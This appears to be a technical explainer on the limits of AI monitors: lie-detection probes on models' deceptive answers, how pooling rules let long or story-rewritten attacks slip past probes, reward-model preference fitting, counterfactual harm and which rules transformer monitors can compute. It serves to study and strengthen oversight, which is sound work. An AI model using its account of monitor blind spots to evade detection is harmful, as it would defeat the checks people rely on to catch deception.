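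Products of inputs also help when the labels alternate around a circle. The *degree* of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs it multiplies together in one term, so x₁x₂ and x₁² have degree 2. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times around a circle. A rule that picks out Monday, Wednesday and Friday switches labels six times in a week, so it needs degree 3. Lee and Kondor tested circular patterns that require degrees 2 to 8. Polynomials one degree too low scored at chance, while those of the required degree classified 98.5% to 99.5% of new points correctly.

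### Truth and negation

Probes for truth show how a training failure can look like a failure of form. A probe trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often fails on "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on truth, the activation is roughly

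τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1, and the difference between true and false statements points along t_G + t_P. A probe with those weights, assuming that the two directions are perpendicular, gives a new statement the score

τ(|t_G|² + p|t_P|²)

For a negated statement, the bracket becomes |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

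*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 0.1. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, true affirmative statements score 0.1 + 0.38 = 0.48 and true negated ones score 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28. The shares were about equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, t_G had the larger share, and the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing and not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

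A linear probe can avoid the reversal by putting all its weight on t_G, which gives τ|t_G|² with or without negation. The linear form was therefore adequate, and the reversal came from training data that lacked negated statements. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates the two directions from both affirmative and negated statements. On lies that a language model generated in realistic scenarios, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across kinds of truth. Probes trained on factual statements failed on sycophancy, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual statements, but training on all the kinds together produced a single direction that worked for them all.

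A model's wrong answers are poor evidence that a probe would fail, because the model may not use a rule that a linear probe can express. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if statements with and without negation were true. Linear probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it.

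### Comparisons and products

XOR is the simplest case of a more general obstacle. Suppose a shop's monitor has to flag replies that give a different address from the one on file, and it does this by adding a score f computed from the file to a score g computed from the reply. For two different addresses A and B, the matching cases score f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B), and the mismatches score f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A). The two matching scores have the same sum as the two mismatching scores, so no threshold can have both mismatches above it and both matches below it. Making f and g large neural networks doesn't help, because the problem comes from adding their outputs. To check whether two things are the same, the monitor has to let the effect of one depend on the other, and multiplying them is the simplest way.

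Relative harm depends on whether the actual or the alternative outcome has the larger value, and checking this doesn't require multiplying the two values. If the activations encoded each value as a number along some direction, a linear probe could subtract one from the other and compare the difference with zero.

Lee and Kondor measured the benefit of products on grammatical agreement. An English subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is a comparison of two binary features. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the activations of a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then compared three ways of combining the scores: a weighted sum, a *full quadratic* with a separate weight for every product of two scores, and a *rank-1* rule that adds a single product of two weighted sums. These are the AUROCs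 for three Pythia models:

| Pythia model | Weighted sum | Full quadratic | Rank-1 | Gain from rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic can express everything the rank-1 rule can, yet it did worse on new pairs. It had 1,830 features and only 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC on those training pairs was at least 0.995. Such *overfitting* is a training failure that a richer form makes more likely, and the problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. On 4,096 raw entries, a rank-1 rule has 12,292 adjustable numbers, while a full quadratic has about 8.4 million, enough by Cover's count to fit almost any labels a developer is likely to have.

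The gains probably overstate what products add to a monitor in practice. Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from different sentences, so the model had never processed the two words together. In ordinary text, the model may already have compared the two words, and a linear probe may then be enough.

### Why polynomials

If a weighted sum isn't enough, a developer can choose from many other formulas. Lee and Kondor narrow the choice by starting from two models that produce identical outputs. A model calculates its output scores by multiplying its final activation vector by a matrix. If two models with vectors of the same length always produce the same scores, and neither has wasted dimensions, then an invertible matrix converts one model's final activations into the other's. If the output layers also add constants, the conversion can include a fixed shift. A matrix multiplication followed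 by a shift is called an *affine* map.

Lee and Kondor argue that a property readable in one of these models should be readable in the other with the same type of probe. The set of available probes should therefore be *affine-stable*, meaning that rewriting any probe in the other model's coordinates gives another probe in the set. They also want probes to be shallow, so that a high score reflects the activations and not the probe's ability to learn. They count a set of probes as shallow if it is a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions. They prove that, apart from the set containing only the zero function, a set has both properties exactly when it consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

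The proof starts from the fact that a finite-dimensional set unchanged by every shift can contain only polynomials, exponentials such as eˣ, waves, and products of these. The set must also be unchanged by every rescaling, so if it contained eˣ, it would also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. These functions are linearly independent, so the set would have infinitely many dimensions. The same argument rules out waves, which leaves only polynomials.

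If the set contains one quadratic term, it must contain every polynomial of degree 2 or less. Suppose it contains x₁². Mixing the coordinates turns this into (x₁ + s·x₂)² = x₁² + 2s·x₁x₂ + s²·x₂² for any number s. Combining the versions for several values of s isolates x₁x₂ and x₂², so the set must contain both. Shifting x₁ by 1 gives x₁² + 2x₁ + 1, and similar combinations isolate x₁ and the constant.

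Linear probes are degree 1 in this scheme, and the next step up is degree 2. Using only a few products of entries doesn't meet the requirement, because which products matter depends on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted one probe with all the products and another with only the 50 most useful. After a change of coordinates, they could rewrite the full probe to give the same scores to within rounding error. The 50-product probe, still restricted to its original products, did far worse than always guessing the average.

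The theorem is less informative about the probes that developers commonly use. Small neural networks of a fixed size fall outside it because adding two of them generally gives a larger network. Rank-1 rules fall outside it for a similar reason, although rewriting one in new coordinates still gives a rank-1 rule. Lee and Kondor also prove the affine relation only for the final layer. The result matters more to developers who want to move a monitor to a new model than to those who will monitor only one, who may not care whether a probe would survive a change of coordinates.

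### Directions that no probe can read

In the context of moving monitors between models, Lee and Kondor define the *probe-invisible subspace* of a set of linear probes as all the directions in which an activation can move without changing any probe's weighted sum. If two probes have weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the third entry doesn't affect either score, so the activations (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 50) get the same scores. With eleven probes on 4,096 entries, the probe-invisible subspace has at least 4,085 dimensions. Two activations that differ only in those dimensions are an indistinguishable pair for any rule that uses only the eleven scores, however complicated.

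The visible part is what two models need to have in common for probes to transfer between them. Lee and Kondor trained probes on one model, used unlabelled text to match the visible parts of its activations with those of another, and transferred the probes without any new labels. To test properties that the set doesn't cover, they left out one of 13 probes at a time. Only 0.3% of the sentiment probe lay in directions visible to the other twelve, and after transfer it performed close to chance on all three target models (AUROC 0.49 to 0.56). This share is only a rough guide to how well a probe transfers, however. It was 16% for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules), but the transferred probe still reached an AUROC of about 0.93, probably because the remaining probes covered related properties.

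### From many tokens to one score

The *pooling rule* that combines a probe's token scores is also part of its form. Suppose a probe has a threshold of 0.5 and scores an alarming token 8 and every other token 0. Suppose also that attention pooling gives the alarming token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The table shows the pooled score when a prompt contains one alarming token.

| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
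|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.008 | 0.000009 |
| Attention | 1.03 | 0.0013 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Mean of each run of ten tokens, then the maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean fails to detect the alarming token in either prompt. Attention detects it in the short prompt, where it has 13% of the total weight, but not in the long one, where 899,999 ordinary tokens outweigh it. To have half the total weight in the long prompt, the alarming token would need about 900,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. A fifth option, using the last token alone, avoids this dilution but works only if the monitored model has carried the information forward to that token.

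The maximum has the opposite weakness. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 1% of the time. With 900,000 tokens, it almost always does. Averaging over short runs before taking the maximum reduces this risk, because a single stray score must then be very high to raise a false alarm.

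Kramár and colleagues found both weaknesses when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of the attention-based probes have several *heads*, each with its own weights, and add up the heads' results.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.73% | 13.55% |
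| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, then used with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Trained and used with a maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two rows show that the linear probe missed long attacks because of the averaging, not its training. The probe in the second row had the same training and differs only in how it pools the scores afterwards, yet it caught over 98% of the attacks. The last row shows that a better pooling rule can largely replace the expensive training on long prompts. No rule was best on every test. The windowed probe missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while the moving average missed 14.15% of them but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

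Pooling also affects whether a probe can compare tokens. A mean only adds up contributions from separate tokens, so it has the same limitation as the address monitor, even if a neural network computes each token's score. Adding two maxima can make the comparison. If a and b are the values of a feature at two tokens, max(a, b) + max(−a, −b) is the larger value minus the smaller, which is zero when the values match and positive otherwise.

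### Richer probes on lies

If being limited to a weighted sum were the main obstacle to detecting lies, more flexible probes should do clearly better. Moustafa and colleagues tested this on four sets of lies. Their *truncated polynomial classifier* adds products of pairs of activation entries to the weighted sum. Another probe, Truth2D, first projects the activations onto two directions, one for truth and one for negation, as Bürger and colleagues recommend. The AUROCs below are for activations about two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column is for the probe mentioned earlier that Moustafa and colleagues trained on half of the same test set, using activations from a follow-up question.

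| Model and type of lie | Linear | Polynomial | Truth2D | Linear, trained on the same type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: being human or an AI | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mistral: the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mistral: wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Mistral: denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Gemma: being human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
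| Gemma: the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Gemma: wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Gemma: denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one in four rows and lost in the other four. Its largest gain, on Gemma's denials of dangerous knowledge, only raised performance from below chance to about chance. Truth2D made little difference. Moustafa and colleagues also converted Gemma's activations into 131,072 *sparse features*, most of them zero for any given input, to try to separate concepts that overlap in the original vectors. Linear probes did no better on these features than on the original activations. The supplementary training data had only 1,000 examples, which may have hurt the polynomial probe most. The paper reports no significance tests.

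The last column is more informative than the comparison between forms. A plain linear probe scored highest in every row when its training data included the right type of lie and it used the activations after the follow-up question. So a weighted sum can express the rule for most of these lies, and the ordinary linear probe failed because of its training data or choice of tokens. These scores are probably too high, because training and testing on the same set may have let the probe exploit shortcuts. The one type of lie on which even this probe did poorly was Gemma's wrong answers in a harmful context, where it reached only 0.61. A useful next test for that case would be to train a polynomial probe on the same half of the data. A clear improvement on the other half would suggest that the linear form had limited the score.

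## Checking reward models and other scores given to one response at a time

A reward model, however large, computes each score from the prompt and one response alone. Its training data are usually comparisons between responses, so developers need to know whether any set of separate scores could reproduce those comparisons.

### From preferences to scores

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

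P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. If p is the probability that A wins, the *log-odds* of A over B are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals r_A − r_B.

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so A's score must be 0.847 above B's, and B's must be 0.847 above C's. That puts A's score 1.695 above C's, which corresponds to people preferring A to C 84.5% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405, and no three scores fit all three percentages. Yet these preferences don't look irrational, since they clearly rank A first, B second and C third.

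Because only differences matter, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. Training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's. A developer who flags every response that scores below −2, whatever the prompt, is assuming that scores are comparable across prompts, which the training objective doesn't ensure.

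### The cycle test

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a test for whether suitable scores exist. They exist if and only if the log-odds of each response beating the next sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.405 = 1.289, so it has no suitable scores. The last term is negative because C beats A only 40% of the time.

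If scores exist, the sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which cancels to zero. Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. We can give one response a score of 0 and score any other response by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first one. Any two chains give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop. The scores are therefore well defined, and they reproduce every comparison.

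If the comparisons connect m responses through E pairs, only E − m + 1 independent loops need checking, because the sums around the other loops follow from those. Observed sums are almost never exactly zero, because each percentage comes from a limited number of votes. With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error of the sum in the example is about 0.37, so 1.289 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. With 20 votes per pair, it would be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

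The developer has to run this test on the labels, because the trained reward model's own scores pass automatically. The labels must also contain loops, so the developer needs at least three responses to some prompts, with many votes on every pair. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no loops and can't fail the test, however badly the model fits.

### What the fitted scores converge to

Training produces scores even if the labels fail the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard training objective equals a constant plus an average, over all compared pairs, of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true preference probability and the model's. This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. The average weights each pair by how often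 it appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence, and which model that is depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

These are the fits for the example:

| Pair | True preference | Fit, all pairs compared equally often | Fit, A and C compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
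| B over C | 70% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| A over C | 60% | 69.7% | 61.4% |

With equal weights, every prediction is off by about ten points, and the preference for A over C appears to be the strongest when it is actually the weakest. Comparing A and C more often corrects that prediction but makes the others worse. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change the predictions.

The fit can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A usually beats both B and C, but B gets the highest fitted score because it beats C so often. The fitted scores imply that B beats A about 53% of the time.

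Xing explains such patterns by uneven attention, modeling the log-odds of a preference as a default tendency plus the real difference in value multiplied by how much attention raters give to it. If attention is the same for every pair, it only stretches the scale, and each response can still be given a single score. If raters easily see what is wrong with C when comparing it with B, but not with A, the log-odds around a loop generally no longer add up to zero. A 50/50 split can then mean either that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that nobody noticed. A developer who wants to catch subtle misconduct needs to tell these apart, but can't do so from the labels alone, because for any set of true values there are default tendencies that would produce exactly the same votes.

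Passing the cycle test is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose raters give every response a bonus for sounding confident. The bonuses cancel around each loop just as the scores do, so the labels pass the test and the reward model learns value plus the confidence bonus. Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to pass. If the preferred and rejected responses come from two separate sources, drawn independently for each prompt, the data always fit the Bradley–Terry model. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the preferred source produces it than the rejected source does, which may not be the property the developer cares about.

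Xing tested how large the problem is in practice using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, the data held 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Fitting a single score to each model lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence for loops to p = 0.06. The votes also pool many prompts and many people, and pooling can create loops even if each person's preferences on each prompt fit the model. So the misfit in these data is probably real but small. The data provide little evidence about comparisons where the flaw is hard to see, which matter most for a monitor.

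### Models that compare two responses directly

A *pairwise model* avoids the restriction by taking both responses as input and predicting which one people prefer. It can represent any set of preference probabilities, including those in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Giving each response two numbers instead of one can be enough. Suppose response i has numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, and the log-odds of response i over response j are uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. In the first example, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.847) and C = (−1, 0.405) then reproduce all three preferences exactly. Multiplying the two responses' numbers makes this possible, as multiplication did for the monitor that had to compare two addresses.

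A pairwise model, however, does not score a response on its own. To use one as a monitor, the developer has to supply a reference response and flag responses that lose to it. The model also does not correct the raters. Xing points out that it may learn their observed preferences, including loops, without recovering the values behind them.

### Relative harm and the missing baseline

Relative harm depends on a comparison with an alternative, which a score for one response at a time leaves out. In the earlier example, recovery in ten days was harmful if standard care would have taken six days and harmless if it would have taken fourteen. A score computed from only the prompt and the reply is the same in both cases, so the two cases form an indistinguishable pair.

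An obvious fix is to score the baseline too and subtract its score from the response's. Suppose the score is minus the number of days of illness. If standard care scores −6 and the advice scores −10, the difference is −4, so the advice caused four extra days of illness. If standard care scores −14 instead, the difference is +4 and the advice did no harm. Subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores.

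This works if the score measures the value of the outcome correctly and the developer knows both outcomes for the case in question. It also works on averages, provided the action affects everyone in the same direction. If it helps some people and hurts others, subtracting average scores gives only the net effect. Richens and colleagues prove that

expected value of the action − expected value of the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm

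Let d be one person's gain from the action, which may be negative. The benefit to that person is max(0, d) and the harm is max(0, −d), so benefit minus harm is d. Averaging over people gives the equation. An action with a net effect of +3 may have a benefit of 3 and no harm, or a benefit of 103 and a harm of 100.

### Counterfactual harm

To keep harm separate from benefit, Richens and colleagues define it for a particular case and then average. Let a be the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, ā the default action and U the value of an outcome to the person affected. The harm is

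h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. The probability is *counterfactual*: it concerns what would have happened to this same person, given everything that did happen.

Their two treatments, which both raise survival from 50% to 80%, show why this matters. In their model, three independent facts about a patient determine whether the patient survives each treatment. Half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic and cures everyone else.

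| Patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| live with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| live only because of the treatment (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| die only because of the treatment (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| die with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |

Both columns have a net effect of 30 points, so subtracting the baseline can't distinguish them. The definition of harm also applies to a single patient. Someone who died after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving without it (10 of the 20 points), while someone who died after treatment 1 would have had no chance of surviving without it.

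A clinical trial reveals only the survival rates of 50% and 80%, not these columns, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't. With those rates, treatment 2 would harm nobody if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, but it would kill 20% of patients unnecessarily if all the allergic patients were robust.

### Why no objective based on outcomes is always safe

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about this gap for *factual* objectives, which average some score J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. An ordinary reward is a factual objective, and so is a learned model of human approval. A choice is *strictly harmful* if another available action has at least as much expected value and less expected harm. The theorem shows that for any factual objective, there is some environment in which maximising it leads to a strictly harmful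 choice.

The proof idea fits into a small example. Half of patients survive untreated, and half survive with either of two drugs, P and Q. Suppose at first that a patient's fate with a drug is independent of his or her fate without it. Each drug then kills 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients who would have lived. Now change how the effects of drug P are distributed among patients, without changing how many survive:

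| Environment | Survival untreated, with P and with Q | Harm from P | Harm from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P mostly kills robust patients | 50%, 50%, 50% | 35% | 25% |
| P mostly kills patients who would have died anyway | 50%, 50%, 50% | 15% | 25% |

J has the same average in both rows, because it depends only on the drug and who lives. An agent choosing between P and Q should choose Q in the first environment and P in the second. But J ranks the drugs the same way in both, so it permits a strictly harmful choice in at least one. Retraining in the new environment doesn't help, since the outcome data haven't changed.

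A developer could try to include the harm in the score, for example by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. This gives the right choice in the environment for which the developer set the penalties, but it stops working when the pattern of allergies changes.

The theorem assumes that the outcome matters enough that neither action is better in every case, and that there is a default action and at least two others. The proof also covers only choices between actions other than the default. Without that restriction, a useless objective that always rewards the default would be a counterexample, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The restriction matters little for a monitor that has to rank many possible replies, because most of them won't be the default. The theorem shows that the bad environments exist, but not that they are common.

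Avoiding the problem requires a causal model of how each person would respond to each action. Richens and colleagues assume that this model is known and that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. In their example, which uses a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect of treatment by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which the trial data can't confirm.

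If no causal model is available, the observed rates still limit the share of people who die under an action but would have lived under the default. That share can't exceed either the share who survive under the default or the share who die under the action. For both treatments the limit is min(50%, 20%) = 20%, so it is safe to use but can't be used to distinguish them. A simulation can do better because it can run the alternative with the same random events. For an AI agent that works on files, a developer could restore a snapshot of the system, take the default action instead and compare the results.

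### Choosing the baseline

A common objection to this definition is that it depends on the choice of default. Richens and colleagues accept this and argue that ordinary judgements of harm depend on it too. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him, because the natural default is that people keep their own property. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

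Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who proposed a rival definition, objected that a default based on normal practice would excuse a standard treatment that happens to injure someone. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison and needn't be the morally right action. When a patient has an allergic reaction to a standard treatment, the question is usually whether the treatment itself did harm, so the appropriate default is no treatment. They also criticise the rival definition for comparing an action with every available alternative. By that standard, treatment 1 is harmful because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2.

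A default isn't always enough to determine whether an action is harmful. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. To count the robbery as harm, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed and measure only Alice's direct effect. In another case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Here they include the effect on Eve's behaviour, so Alice's action counts as harmless. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so the formula doesn't determine which measure to use. A specification for relative harm should therefore state both the default and whether the comparison includes the reactions of others.

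### Rewards for sequences of actions

A developer may want to score each step of an agent's run and add up the scores. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by maximising such a total, the standard score is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. The total, called the *return*, usually weights a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is slightly below 1.

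In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of individual runs. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Many companies have a similar rule for payments, which requires one account to create a payment and a different account to approve it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rewards for creating a payment with account 1 or 2, and q₁ and q₂ the discounted rewards for approving it with account 1 or 2.

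| Created with | Approved with | Allowed? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| account 1 | account 2 | yes | p₁ + q₂ |
| account 2 | account 1 | yes | p₂ + q₁ |
| account 1 | account 1 | no | p₁ + q₁ |
| account 2 | account 2 | no | p₂ + q₂ |

The returns of the two allowed runs add up to the same total as those of the two forbidden runs, so the allowed runs can't both score higher than both forbidden ones. This is the XOR problem again, with the two inputs occurring at different steps. If the state at the approval step records who created the payment, the reward can penalise approval by the same account, which solves the problem. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. You can't tell from its position alone which way it has been going.

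For a finite environment that the developer can describe completely, a program can settle whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For each policy on either list, calculate how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with these frequencies as weights.
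3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least some margin.
4. If a positive margin is possible, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because, by a standard fact about Markov rewards, any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time without ever making it worse. A series of such changes that starts from an unacceptable policy can reach the acceptable set only through the fringe, so if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they also beat every other unacceptable policy.

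The algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. But the input can be large. Ten states and three actions already give 59,049 policies to put in order, and nobody can list the states of an open-ended conversation. The method therefore suits small workflows such as the payment system. Abel and colleagues also show that the problem becomes NP-hard, and so probably intractable in general, if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list such as 0 and 1.

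A negative answer may also depend on how strictly the developer states the task. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equal and the fourth worse, but a reward that slightly favours action 1 in each state ranks all three above the fourth. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. More sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies only had to rank above the others and did not have to be equal.

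### Risk, priorities and what remains possible

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies classes of tasks with the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one optimal, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. By that standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, so it can't express "safety first, and helpfulness only to break ties", except in trivial cases.

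Attitudes to risk are also hard to express. An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 points to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A cautious developer might want the agent to maximise the expected square root of the return instead, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make an agent do this if the discount is at least 0.5. At those discounts, if two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return under the other. This also rules out logarithms and the other usual ways of modelling caution. They don't know whether the result holds for discounts below 0.5, but developers rarely use such values.

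The same limit applies to a monitor that adds up penalties. Suppose a developer wants the penalty for leaking customer records to grow with the square of the number leaked, so that three records count nine times as much as one. A fixed penalty per record can't do this. If the state includes a running count, the monitor can give a penalty of 1 for the first record, 3 for the second and 5 for the third, for a total of 9 (ignoring the discount). Skalse and Abate note a similar exception for environments where each state can be reached in only one way, so that the state reveals the whole history. The reward then works only in the environment the developer designed it for.

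The last class consists of *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this task in any one known environment, because the developer can work out which states have a way back and penalise the others. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in every environment.

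For instance, a developer may want an agent never to delete a file that nobody could restore. The command to delete a file is the same whether or not a backup exists, so a monitor that scores only the command will either penalize harmless deletions or allow permanent losses. The monitor needs to check for a backup before it scores the command.

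## Checking monitors that are themselves language models

A language model that reads transcripts can express far more rules than a probe. Its attention layers compare tokens with one another, so it can check an address in a reply against the one on file, or search a log for a backup before judging a deletion. The number of steps it can carry out in sequence before giving a verdict still limits which rules it can express.

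### What a single pass can compute

A *forward pass* is one trip through the model's layers, and it produces one token or one score. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer transcript adds work to each layer but no extra layers. A model with 40 layers has 40 rounds to combine information, whether the transcript has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with *circuits*, networks of simple gates. A circuit's *depth* is the largest number of gates a signal passes through before it reaches the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*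 (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a forward pass stays within TC⁰ if the number of digits in its calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These proofs replace each calculation in a layer with a small constant-depth circuit and join the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

TC⁰ covers much of what a monitor has to do, including counting, sorting and arithmetic. A single pass could in principle tell whether an agent deleted more than 100 files, because the order of the deletions doesn't matter. Order matters more when the agent keeps changing the same things. Suppose it has five files in numbered slots, with the customer database in slot 2, and runs one of these logs:

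| Log 1 | Database is then in | Log 2 | Database is then in |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap 1 and 2 | slot 1 | swap 1 and 4 | slot 2 |
| swap 1 and 4 | slot 4 | swap 1 and 2 | slot 1 |
| swap 3 and 5 | slot 4 | swap 3 and 5 | slot 1 |
| swap 2 and 4 | slot 2 | swap 2 and 4 | slot 1 |
| delete slot 2 | (deleted) | delete slot 2 | slot 1 |

Only the first log destroys the database, but both contain the same five commands, so counting commands can't separate them. The task is easy if you note the new position after each swap. Without notes, the best known method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. It takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and one more each time the log doubles. Problems that circuits can solve this way, with depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length, form the class NC¹. There is a constant-depth method for four files or fewer, but nobody has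 found one for five.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC⁰ if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | proved |
| One pass at fixed precision stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates | proved |
| AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long list contains an odd or an even number of 1s | proved |
| TC⁰ circuits can't follow the order of five files through a long log | conjectured |
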